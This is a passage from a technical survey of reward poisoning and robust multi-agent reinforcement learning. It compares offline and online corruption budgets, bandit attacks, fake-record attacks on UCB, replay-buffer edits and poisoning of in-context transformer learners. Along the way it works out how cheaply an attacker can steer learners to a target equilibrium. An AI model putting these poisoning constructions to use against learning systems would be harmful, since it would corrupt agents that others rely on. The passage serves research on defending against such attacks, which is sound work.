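When the range of rewards is a ball, planning for the worst case can move the players from (A,A) to (B,B) even without an attack. Suppose the nominal rewards are the true ones and the ball's radius α is 0.0141, the smallest that allows changes of 0.01 to both of a player's rewards at once. If player 2 plays A, player 1 loses 0.01 for each unit of probability it moves from A to B, but at first this lowers its penalty by 0.0141 per unit. Its best choice is to play B about 21% of the time. Against such an opponent, B earns about 0.20 more than A, far more than any difference in penalties, so player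 2 switches to B and player 1 follows. The only robust equilibrium is (B,B). Any α slightly above 0.01, the margin of (A,A), has the same effect.

Robust planning can also stabilise a policy. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) describes a game between a fisherman, who may fish illegally, and a patrol. The game is played in two cities and differs between them only slightly, in the value of one parameter. The ordinary equilibria of the two cities differ substantially, but when each player allows for an error of 0.005 in the parameter, both cities have the same unique robust equilibrium. A uniform penalty would have left the two ordinary equilibria in place.

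### Why zero-sum games become hard

Linear programming can solve an ordinary two-player zero-sum game quickly. But McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even when the nominal game is zero-sum with one state and one step and each reward has its own range.

With separate ranges, each player plans for the lowest possible reward at every joint action. The two players' lowest rewards need not sum to zero, so the players may in effect be solving a general-sum game. The next table gives separate ranges for the two-action game, where player 1's rewards are certain and player 2's may be anywhere between the nominal value and the worst case.

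| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Nominal rewards | Player 2's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10, −10 | −10 |
| A, B | 0, 0 | −10.01 |
| B, A | 9.99, −9.99 | −20 |
| B, B | 1, −1 | −19 |

The nominal rewards add up to zero in every row. The last column is player 2's true reward in the two-action game minus 20, and subtracting a constant from all of a player's rewards does not affect its choices. The robust equilibria of this zero-sum game are therefore the ordinary equilibria of the two-action game. The same construction works for any two-player general-sum game, so a fast method for solving robust zero-sum games would also solve every two-player general-sum game.

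The problem disappears if the penalty splits by player, which means that player 1's penalty is the sum of a part Ω₁(x) that depends only on its own policy and a part that depends only on player 2's, and likewise for player 2. Neither player can influence the part that depends on the other's policy, so it makes no difference to what that player does. The planner can drop both of these parts and give the players a common objective,

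Σ x_a y_b r_ab − Ω₁(x) + Ω₂(y),

which player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises. This game is zero-sum again, and known methods solve it in polynomial time if Ω₁ and Ω₂ are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The Euclidean ball qualifies because its penalty α‖x‖ depends only on the player's own policy. Ranges of equal width also split, since their penalty is constant. In the table above, player 2's ranges have widths of 0, 10.01, 10.01 and 18, which no sum of one number per action can reproduce.

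### Training against a player that chooses the rewards

Zhang and colleagues treat the uncertainty as an extra player, called nature, that picks the worst rewards for each agent. In their algorithm, R-MADDPG, each agent has a policy network, a network that estimates its Q function, and an opposing nature network. The Q estimate uses nature's reward instead of the environment's. The agent adjusts its policy to raise its estimated return, while nature adjusts the rewards to lower it.

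They compared R-MADDPG with MADDPG, a standard algorithm without this protection, on small simulated tasks with random noise of various strengths added to the rewards. In one task, keep-away, an agent tries to occupy a target while an adversary tries to stop it. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent on the target against an adversary trained with MADDPG.

| Agent's training | No noise | Noise level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
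|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.76 | 6.23 | 3.75 | 1.37 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.05 | 10.15 | 7.21 | 5.35 |

Training against nature helped at every noise level but reduced the agent's performance by more than two thirds when the rewards were accurate. The protected agent did twice as well with mild noise as with none, which suggests that caution was not the only cause of the loss. Other tasks showed no such loss. Teams of three that had to occupy three landmarks succeeded almost every time without noise under either algorithm, and those trained with R-MADDPG succeeded much more often than those trained with MADDPG under heavy noise. In a hunting task without noise, R-MADDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 3.40 times per episode, compared with 2.31 for MADDPG predators, although the uncertainty in both figures was large.

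These experiments provide little evidence about reward poisoning. The noise scattered rewards around their true values, so it largely averaged out over many samples, whereas an attacker would push rewards consistently in one direction. The meta-reviewer called the paper borderline and asked for a more extensive and accurate empirical evaluation (NeurIPS, 2020).

Later work reused the idea. *Multi-agent Attention Actor-Critic Algorithm for Load Balancing in Cellular Networks* (2023) adds a nature player so that agents in a mobile network learn to cooperate against the worst case. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) considers uncertainty in rewards and transitions together.

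### Worst cases that contradict each other

Suppose a payoff in a zero-sum game may be −1 or 1 for player 1. Player 1 plans for −1 and player 2 plans for 1, but these assumptions cannot both be right. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) describes the same conflict for uncertain transitions. Each player faces its own worst-case environment, so the players' worst-case values no longer sum to zero. Normally, the most player 1 can guarantee itself equals the least to which player 2 can hold it, but this equality no longer applies.

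A robust equilibrium is a poor forecast of what the agents will earn, because no single reward function would be the worst for all of them. Each agent is still guaranteed at least its own worst-case value if the true rewards are in the set it planned for and the others keep to their policies.

A designer who cares about only one player in a zero-sum game can avoid the conflict by assuming the worst for that player from both the opponent and the uncertainty. If each reward has its own separate range, this is an ordinary zero-sum game with that player's rewards set to their lowest values, so it is easy to solve, and the guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves that the equality also holds for uncertain transitions when the learner faces the opponent and the uncertainty together.

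Roch and Wang find a more serious problem in never-ending games where players maximize their long-run average reward. They construct a zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no robust equilibrium in policies that stay fixed over time. A small change in policy can change which states the players get stuck in under the worst-case transitions, so their worst-case average reward can jump. An equilibrium does exist if every state remains reachable from every other under all policies and all possible transitions.

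### Where the range comes from

Somebody has to choose the range of rewards used for robust planning. If the range is too narrow, the guarantee weakens gradually. When a true reward can lie outside its range by up to e, an agent's return over H steps can fall below its guaranteed value by at most H × e. If the range is too wide, the agents may give up good actions unnecessarily. An agent choosing between a reward known to be 0.6 and one estimated at 1 that may be wrong by 0.5 takes the 0.6, because the other could be as low as 0.5. If the estimate was accurate, the agent loses 0.4, which is the opportunity cost that Crespi and colleagues describe.

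In the two-action game, how the allowed error varies between joint actions matters more than its overall size. Suppose the players see the altered rewards but trust their records of (A,A) more, perhaps because they have played it for a long time. They allow an error of 0.01 there and 0.03 everywhere else. Against A, a player can now count on 9.98 from A and only 9.97 from B, so (A,A) is a robust equilibrium again, alongside (B,B). If the players instead trusted (A,A) less than the other joint actions, they could abandon it even when the nominal rewards were accurate. Their protection comes from knowing which rewards are less reliable. The pessimistic methods for stored data infer some of this from the number of records, but an attacker may choose to alter the rewards that the agents trust most.

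### Learning when rewards or transitions are uncertain

If each reward has its own range of known width, learning a robust equilibrium is no harder than learning an ordinary one, because an agent can subtract the width from every reward it receives and run any standard algorithm, such as Jin and colleagues' V-learning. If the width depends on the other agents' actions, the agent also has to observe them. For sets such as the ball, the amount to subtract depends on the policy, so the agents need an algorithm for regularised games.

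Uncertain transitions are harder to handle than uncertain rewards because the average of the worst cases can differ from the worst case of the average. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two joint actions that the players choose equally often. One always leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1. If the environment can redirect half the probability after either action, the worst-case values are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. If the planner averages the transitions first, each state has probability one half, and the environment can redirect all of the better state's share, so the worst case is 0. A learner therefore cannot estimate the worst case correctly from a single observed transition per action. McMahan and colleagues show that solving zero-sum games with known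 rewards and uncertain transitions is PPAD-hard, even with just two states and two steps.

Wang's algorithm draws a batch of next states from a simulator each time the agents try a joint action. It learns an α-approximate robust coarse correlated equilibrium from about

S · A · H⁵ · D⁴ / α⁴

samples, where S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any agent has, and D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ. Here ρ is the share of probability that the environment can redirect, or the smallest such share if it differs between agents. The earlier bound for the same model was S · H³ · D / α² times the number of joint actions. With ten agents, ten actions each, ten steps, ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the new bound is about 12,500 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two agents, the old bound is 8,000 times smaller, because the new one grows faster with H, D and 1/α.

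Agents without a simulator also have to reach a state before they can learn about it. Wang reports that the regret bounds in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) still grow with the number of joint actions. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that an earlier online method works only if the uncertainty level is at most the larger of α/(SH²) and p/H, where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps, and p is the smallest positive transition probability. With ten states, ten steps, α = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the uncertainty level can be at most 0.001.

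Wang's guarantee assumes that the agents know the rewards exactly. It covers small errors in how a simulator models the environment's transitions, but would not protect the agents from an attacker who changes their rewards.

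## Why offline and online guarantees do not carry over to each other

Defences for stored data limit the harm from a given share of false records, while defences for live learning limit the harm from a given total change in rewards. A proof about one limit implies little about the other, because the attackers act at different times, see different things and have different changes counted against their budgets.

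| | Stored data | Live learning |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Once, before the agents learn | At any step, while they learn |
| What it sees of the agents' choices | The recorded actions, but nothing the learners do later | Each joint action, before it changes the rewards |
| What it pays for | Every edit, including edits to joint actions the agents will never play | Changes to the rewards of actions the agents actually play |
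| What limits it | Coverage, because it can edit only the joint actions in the data | Exploration, because it pays again when agents try other actions |
| What counts as success | The target is the only equilibrium of every game the learners might infer | Off-target choices and total cost both grow more slowly than T |
| Whether learners can get clean data later | Only if they go on learning after the attack | Only if the attacker stops or leaves some rewards alone |
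| Budget in the main defences | Share of false records, ε | Total change to the utilities of all actions, C |

### Converting one budget into the other

In a dataset of the two-action game with 100 records of each joint action and rewards between −10 and 10, an attacker who shifts every reward by 0.01 makes a total change of 8, with a contamination fraction of 100%. An attacker who changes both rewards in one (A,A) record from 10 to −10 makes a total change of 40, with a contamination fraction of 0.25%. In general, replacing a share ε of N records changes the rewards by at most εNnw in total, where n is the number of rewards per record and w is the width of their range. A bound on the total change does not limit the contamination fraction, because even a tiny total change can be spread across every record.

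An attacker can often choose between making large changes to a few records and small changes to many. To make averaging learners play (A,B), it has to change the rewards by 103 in total. It can do this in 11 records, a contamination fraction of 2.75%. It lowers player 1's reward from 1 to −10 in nine records of (B,B) and from 1 to −1 in a tenth, and lowers player 2's reward from 10 to 8 in one record of (A,A). Or it can spread the same total over 300 records, mostly by raising player 1's reward by 0.505 at (A,B) and lowering it by 0.505 at (B,B).

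Using the median reward of each joint action protects learners against the concentrated edit, which leaves at least 90 of every 100 records genuine, but not against the spread-out edit, which falsifies every record of (B,B). The bound that Nika and colleagues prove for zero-sum games is also uninformative for the spread-out edit. It grows with ε, so when ε is 75% it allows any gap, however small each change is.

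A different bound covers the spread-out edit. This edit moves no average by more than 0.505, so no agent can gain more than 1.01 by deviating in the true game. At (A,B), player 1 could gain 1. The two kinds of protection can also be combined. If an attacker shifts all records of each joint action equally, by at most δ, the data match another game within δ of the true one. If a robust learner's gap in that game is at most G, its gap in the true game is at most G + 2Hδ, provided the shifted game still meets the learner's assumptions.

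In the zero-sum guarantee of Tsuchiya and colleagues, the bound is the same however the attacker spreads the online budget C across rounds. For example, C = 1,000 over a million rounds could mean a change of 0.001 in every round or a change of 1 in every thousandth round. This guarantee is of little use for stored data. Suppose agents treat the stored averages as a simulator and play T rounds against each other. An edit that moves an average by δ then gives them the same false value in every round, which makes the corruption level δT. The guarantee limits each player's gain to roughly 2δ, which the simple bound already gives without a special learning rule.

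The offline guarantee also gives little protection on data from a live attack. Suppose an attacker steers agents towards (B,B) by lowering their rewards only at (A,A). With the regret assumed in the earlier example, the agents play (A,A) in at most 2% of a million steps. A learner that later receives the log would face a contamination fraction of at most 2%, but every reward recorded for (A,A) would be false, so no robust estimate could recover the true value of (A,A) from those records.

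### One payment or many

With rewards divided by 10 to fit between 0 and 1, the offline edit for (A,B) changes the rewards by a total of 10.3. If the agents then follow the learned policy without learning further, the attacker doesn't need to change any more rewards. The total change therefore depends on the size of the dataset and not on how many steps the agents play.

A live attacker has to change rewards almost every time the agents play (A,B), because player 1 already earns the lowest possible reward there. With the shrinking bonus described earlier, these changes add up to at most about 76,000 after a million steps, and the total keeps growing. The offline edit would reach that total only if the dataset had about 740,000 records of each joint action. Liu and Lai avoid the problem by assuming that every agent's average reward under the target is above zero.

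The single-agent version of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) show in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can steer two standard bandit algorithms to almost any arm by lowering the rewards of the other arms. The attacker doesn't need to know the average rewards in advance, and its changes to the rewards over T rounds add up to order log T. They note that raising the target arm's reward instead would take a total change proportional to T, because the learner chooses the target in nearly every round of a successful attack. Their attacker can lower rewards without limit, so unlike an attacker on (A,B), it never has to raise the target's reward.

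### Why cheap attacks do not contradict safe learning

Two results seem to conflict. An attacker can make agents play (A,B) in almost every round at a total cost of order T^(3/4), so the average cost per round tends to zero. Yet Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that corruption raises an agent's true regret by at most 2C. If C grows more slowly than T, agents with low observed regret should also have low true regret. Player 1 does not, because it forgoes 0.1 in each round that it plays A against B.

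The attacker's cost and the corruption level C measure different things. In round t, the attacker offers player 1 a reward of t^(−1/4) for A and hides the 0.1 that B would otherwise earn. If player 1 plays A, the attacker's cost is only t^(−1/4), because nobody receives the reward for B. C instead includes the larger of the two changes, which is at least 0.1, in every round, whatever player 1 does.

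| Rounds | Attacker's cost while the agents play (A,B), at most | Corruption level C for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1.3 million | 10 million |

The guarantee therefore allows player 1 a true regret of about 200,000 after a million rounds, and the attack causes about 100,000.

A cleverer attack would not escape this. Suppose an agent could truly gain g per round by deviating from the target, but plays the target in nearly every round. Its true regret is then about gT. True and observed regret differ by at most 2C, so the observed regret can stay small only if

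C ≥ gT/2, approximately.

For (A,B), that is 50,000 after a million rounds. Balcan and Braverman's result for a fixed payoff table has the same factor of one half, because the attacker can split the change between the target action and the alternative. An even split gives the smallest possible C, but the attacker then has to change the reward by about 0.05 every round that player 1 plays A.

The bound disappears when g is zero, as it is for (B,B), so an attacker can still move agents from (A,A) to (B,B) with a small C.

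The difference between cost and C also depends on feedback. Under full-information feedback, player 1 sees what B would have earned, so the attacker has to falsify that number in every round. The attacker's real cost is at least about 50,000 after a million rounds and grows in proportion to T. Low-cost attacks on targets that are not equilibria therefore rely on agents seeing only the rewards of the actions they take. Designers could raise the cost of such attacks by also showing agents what their other actions would have earned, if designers can calculate this reliably.

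### Attackers who move before or after the choice

Research on bandits separates the two measures more explicitly. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), the learner chooses a probability for each arm, and the attacker then sets the false rewards of all arms before the learner draws one. The attacker's budget, here called C′, is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the attacker sees the chosen arm before acting, and C counts only changes to the rewards the learner receives.

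An attacker that moves first can produce the same false rewards as one that moves second by deciding in advance how to alter each arm's reward. Moving second helps the attacker because only the change to the chosen arm counts against its budget each round, rather than the largest change to any arm.

This advantage is large. Wang and colleagues show that if a learner has regret R(T) without an attack, some attacker with a budget of order R(T) can make its regret grow in proportion to T. This matches Liu and Lai's bounds for games. With R(T) = √T and a million rounds, the attacker needs a budget of about 1,000, ignoring constants. If changes to every arm's reward counted against the budget, the attacker would need a budget proportional to T for the same effect.

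Even a learner that knows C loses on the order of KC in the worst case, compared with C′ when changes to all arms count toward the attacker's budget. The factor K arises because, over KC rounds, the learner must play at least one arm no more than C times. If that arm is the best one, the attacker can hide its advantage for the whole period with a budget of C. An attacker that had to alter the arm's reward in every round would run out of budget K times sooner.

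Wang and colleagues match this lower bound with an algorithm that widens its confidence interval for each arm by C/N, where N is the number of times it has played the arm. It drops an arm only when its interval lies clearly below another's. If the learner does not know C, their best additive bound rises to order √(KT) + KC². With two arms, a million rounds and C = 100, the bounds are about 1,600 for known C and 21,400 for unknown C, ignoring constants and logarithms. With C = 1,000, the bound for unknown C exceeds the largest possible regret.

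A guarantee stated in terms of C also covers an attacker with the same budget C′, because the change to the chosen arm is never larger than the largest change to any arm, but the reverse does not hold. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about attackers it calls strong and weak, and defends against the strong kind, which sees the action before changing the reward. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) considers an attacker that also knows the true reward function and sees the random noise in each reward.

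The online guarantees for games described earlier are all of the C′ type. An equivalent guarantee against attackers whose budget counts only changes to the rewards of played actions would need a term like KC or KC², and would have to hold while every other agent is also learning.

### Poisoned data followed by clean play

Many systems learn from a log first and then keep learning in use, so an attacker may poison the first stage but have no access to the second. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) studies an early case between offline and online learning. The learner updates only after each batch of rounds, and the attacker edits the stored history just before an update so that the learner will probably choose the target arm next.

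Whether clean experience undoes the poisoning depends on the target and on how much the agents explore. For (A,B), the attacker can distribute its 10.3 to trap agents that never explore. It records player 1's reward as 0.001 at (A,B) and 0 at (B,B), and player 2's reward as 0.998 at (A,A). The agents then play (A,B) live with true rewards and keep updating their averages. Player 1's average for (A,B) falls towards 0 but never below the 0 recorded for (B,B), so player 1 never has a reason to switch. Neither does player 2, who receives 0.999, more than the 0.998 recorded for (A,A).

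The agents leave (A,B) if player 1 tries B just once after two steps of live play. It receives 0.1, which raises its average for (B,B) to 0.00099. By then its average for (A,B) has fallen to 0.00098, so it switches to B, and both agents settle at (B,B).

Had the attacker's target been (B,B), clean experience would not have helped, because (B,B) is an equilibrium of the true game.

An attacker can add enough fake records to reduce the uncertainty that drives a learner to explore. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack on UCB, a bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as records of that arm accumulate. The attacker may only add records with permitted rewards, like someone posting fake reviews. The number of records added is a third kind of budget, different from ε and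 C.

The hardest target is an arm whose true reward is close to the minimum. Genuine rewards will dilute any fake praise, so keeping its average ρ above the minimum for T rounds takes about Tρ/R fake records, where R is the range of the rewards. For each competing arm, the attacker adds records with the lowest reward until the bonus falls below ρ, which takes about 9σ² log T/ρ² records, where σ measures the noise. A larger ρ makes the first part more expensive and the second cheaper. The best balance gives a total of order

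T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3),

with two thirds of the records praising the target. Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack that makes UCB choose such a target in every live round can do substantially better. If the target's true reward is well above the minimum, order K log T records are enough.

In tests with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the attack's target was a film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked. UCB chose it in every live round of every test, although all the live feedback was genuine. For ten films and a million rounds, with σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records.

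Neither type of guarantee covers this attack. The log contained only five genuine records per film, so by the formula more than 99.9% of it would be false, far beyond what robust statistics can handle. The live rewards were all true, so the corruption level during play was zero, but a theorem about live learning from scratch doesn't apply because UCB started with false reward estimates.

A simple defence is to discard the log and learn only from live rewards, which restores the ordinary online guarantee. This may do little harm over a long run, but the log is often there to prevent early mistakes that would be expensive or dangerous. Zeng and colleagues assume a learner that treats all its data as reliable, and suggest discounting or auditing old records as future work.

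### Replay buffers

Neural-network learners usually store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times. An attacker with access to the buffer can edit the stored copy of a reward after the agent has received the true one. The attacker makes only one edit, but the false reward may influence many updates. This attack combines features of the offline and online settings, since the attacker edits stored data while new experience keeps arriving.

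In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a single learner that trains offline and then online. They corrupted 30% of the offline dataset, and each new trajectory had a 50% chance of being corrupted as it entered the buffer. Their method keeps the policy learned offline, trains a second one alongside it, and chooses between the actions the two propose. It penalises actions that have both a low estimated value and a low probability, because corruption tends to make policies try bad actions at random.

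With random corruption of rewards, the average score on three simulated robots was 66 after offline training. Continuing training with the same robust algorithm raised it to 70, adding a second policy raised it to 83, and the full method reached 92. Training more often on each new piece of experience slightly worsened performance under corruption overall, although it helped when actions were corrupted. The overall decline would be expected if false records do more damage each time the learner reuses them. The main tests used random noise and one learner, so they give only indirect evidence about an attacker who wants a group to reach a particular equilibrium.

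### Learners that read their past rewards

A false reward normally has no effect once training has stopped, but in-context learners are an exception. These are transformers that take a record of their recent actions and rewards as input and use it to adapt to a new task without changing their weights, so anyone who alters the record can still change the models' behavior.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests a defence against this for a single learner. The researchers trained a transformer on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. In every round, the attackers learned to reduce the transformer's true reward, and the transformer learned to predict the best action from the poisoned record. The bandit tasks lasted 500 steps and had five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker had a 40% chance of being able to alter each reward.

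The table shows true regret when each learner faces an attacker trained against it. Choosing arms at random would give an expected regret of about 167.

| Learner | Under attack | Without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24 | 13 |
| Transformer without it | 59 | 12 |
| Thompson sampling | 94 | 9 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 93 | 10 |
| UCB | 88 | 16 |
| Robust UCB | 83 | 16 |

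The trained transformer did much better than bandit algorithms designed for corruption. One reason may be that it had learned which tasks are likely, so it could discount rewards that no plausible task would produce. General-purpose algorithms don't have this information. The attacker could shift each altered reward by up to 3, or about 600 in total over 500 steps, so a regret bound proportional to C would have been meaningless.

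The protection depended heavily on the type of attacker. When the attacker adapted to the learner's past behaviour, regret rose to 88 for a transformer trained only on fixed attackers. Training on adaptive attackers reduced this to 37, but regret without an attack was then 21. In a small grid world with two goals, adversarial training raised the average reward from 144 to 242 under attack, but lowered it from 307 to 267 when the rewards were not corrupted.

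The threat model combines features of the offline and online settings. The attacker sees each action before changing its reward, as in online learning, but can act only in a random share ε of the steps. When ε is 40%, an average of 60% of each arm's rewards are genuine. Liu and Lai's attacker can choose when to act and falsify every reward for an unwanted action, so it may do more damage with a contamination fraction of 2% than this attacker does with 40%.

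The method would be difficult to extend to games because training requires an oracle that provides the best action for each task, and in a game the best action depends on what the other learners do.

### What a joint guarantee would have to assume

*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) gives the nearest theoretical result for repeated rounds of poisoned data. A single learner deploys a policy, collects data, retrains and deploys again, while an attacker corrupts a share ε of the data. The deployed policy changes the environment, as when a recommender system alters its users' tastes. Retraining converges to a policy that is close to optimal in the environment that policy creates, with an error proportional to √ε.

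The proof relies on two assumptions that a result for games would probably also need. The first is that every deployed policy gives every action in every state at least some minimum probability. The second is that a small change in policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. In a Markov game, the second assumption would have to limit how strongly agents react to each other, because each agent's environment includes the other agents' policies. Without such a limit, old data could become misleading even if nobody had tampered with it.

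The minimum exploration rate determines how much corruption the agents can tolerate. Suppose two agents with ten actions each play an equilibrium but choose at random 10% of the time. A particular deviation by one agent then makes up about 0.9% of the data. If the attacker can choose which records to falsify, ε must stay below about 0.45% for most records of that deviation to be genuine. For a joint action in which both agents deviate, the limit is about 0.005%. Zero-sum games need only the records in which one agent deviates, so a joint guarantee is more realistic there.

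The attacker's budget would also have to cover both stages, because a limit on the share of false records in the log does not restrict changes to later rewards, and a limit on live changes does not restrict errors in the agents' initial beliefs. During play, either the budget must count changes to the rewards of actions that nobody took, or the guarantee must allow for the greater damage an attacker can do when only changes to the rewards of played actions count. The agents would need an upper bound on the corruption in the log, or enough clean experience to test the log's accuracy.

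These assumptions could at best bound the Nash gap. Protecting the agents' payoffs in a general-sum game would require a further assumption, for example that the true game has only one equilibrium and that every near-equilibrium gives similar payoffs.
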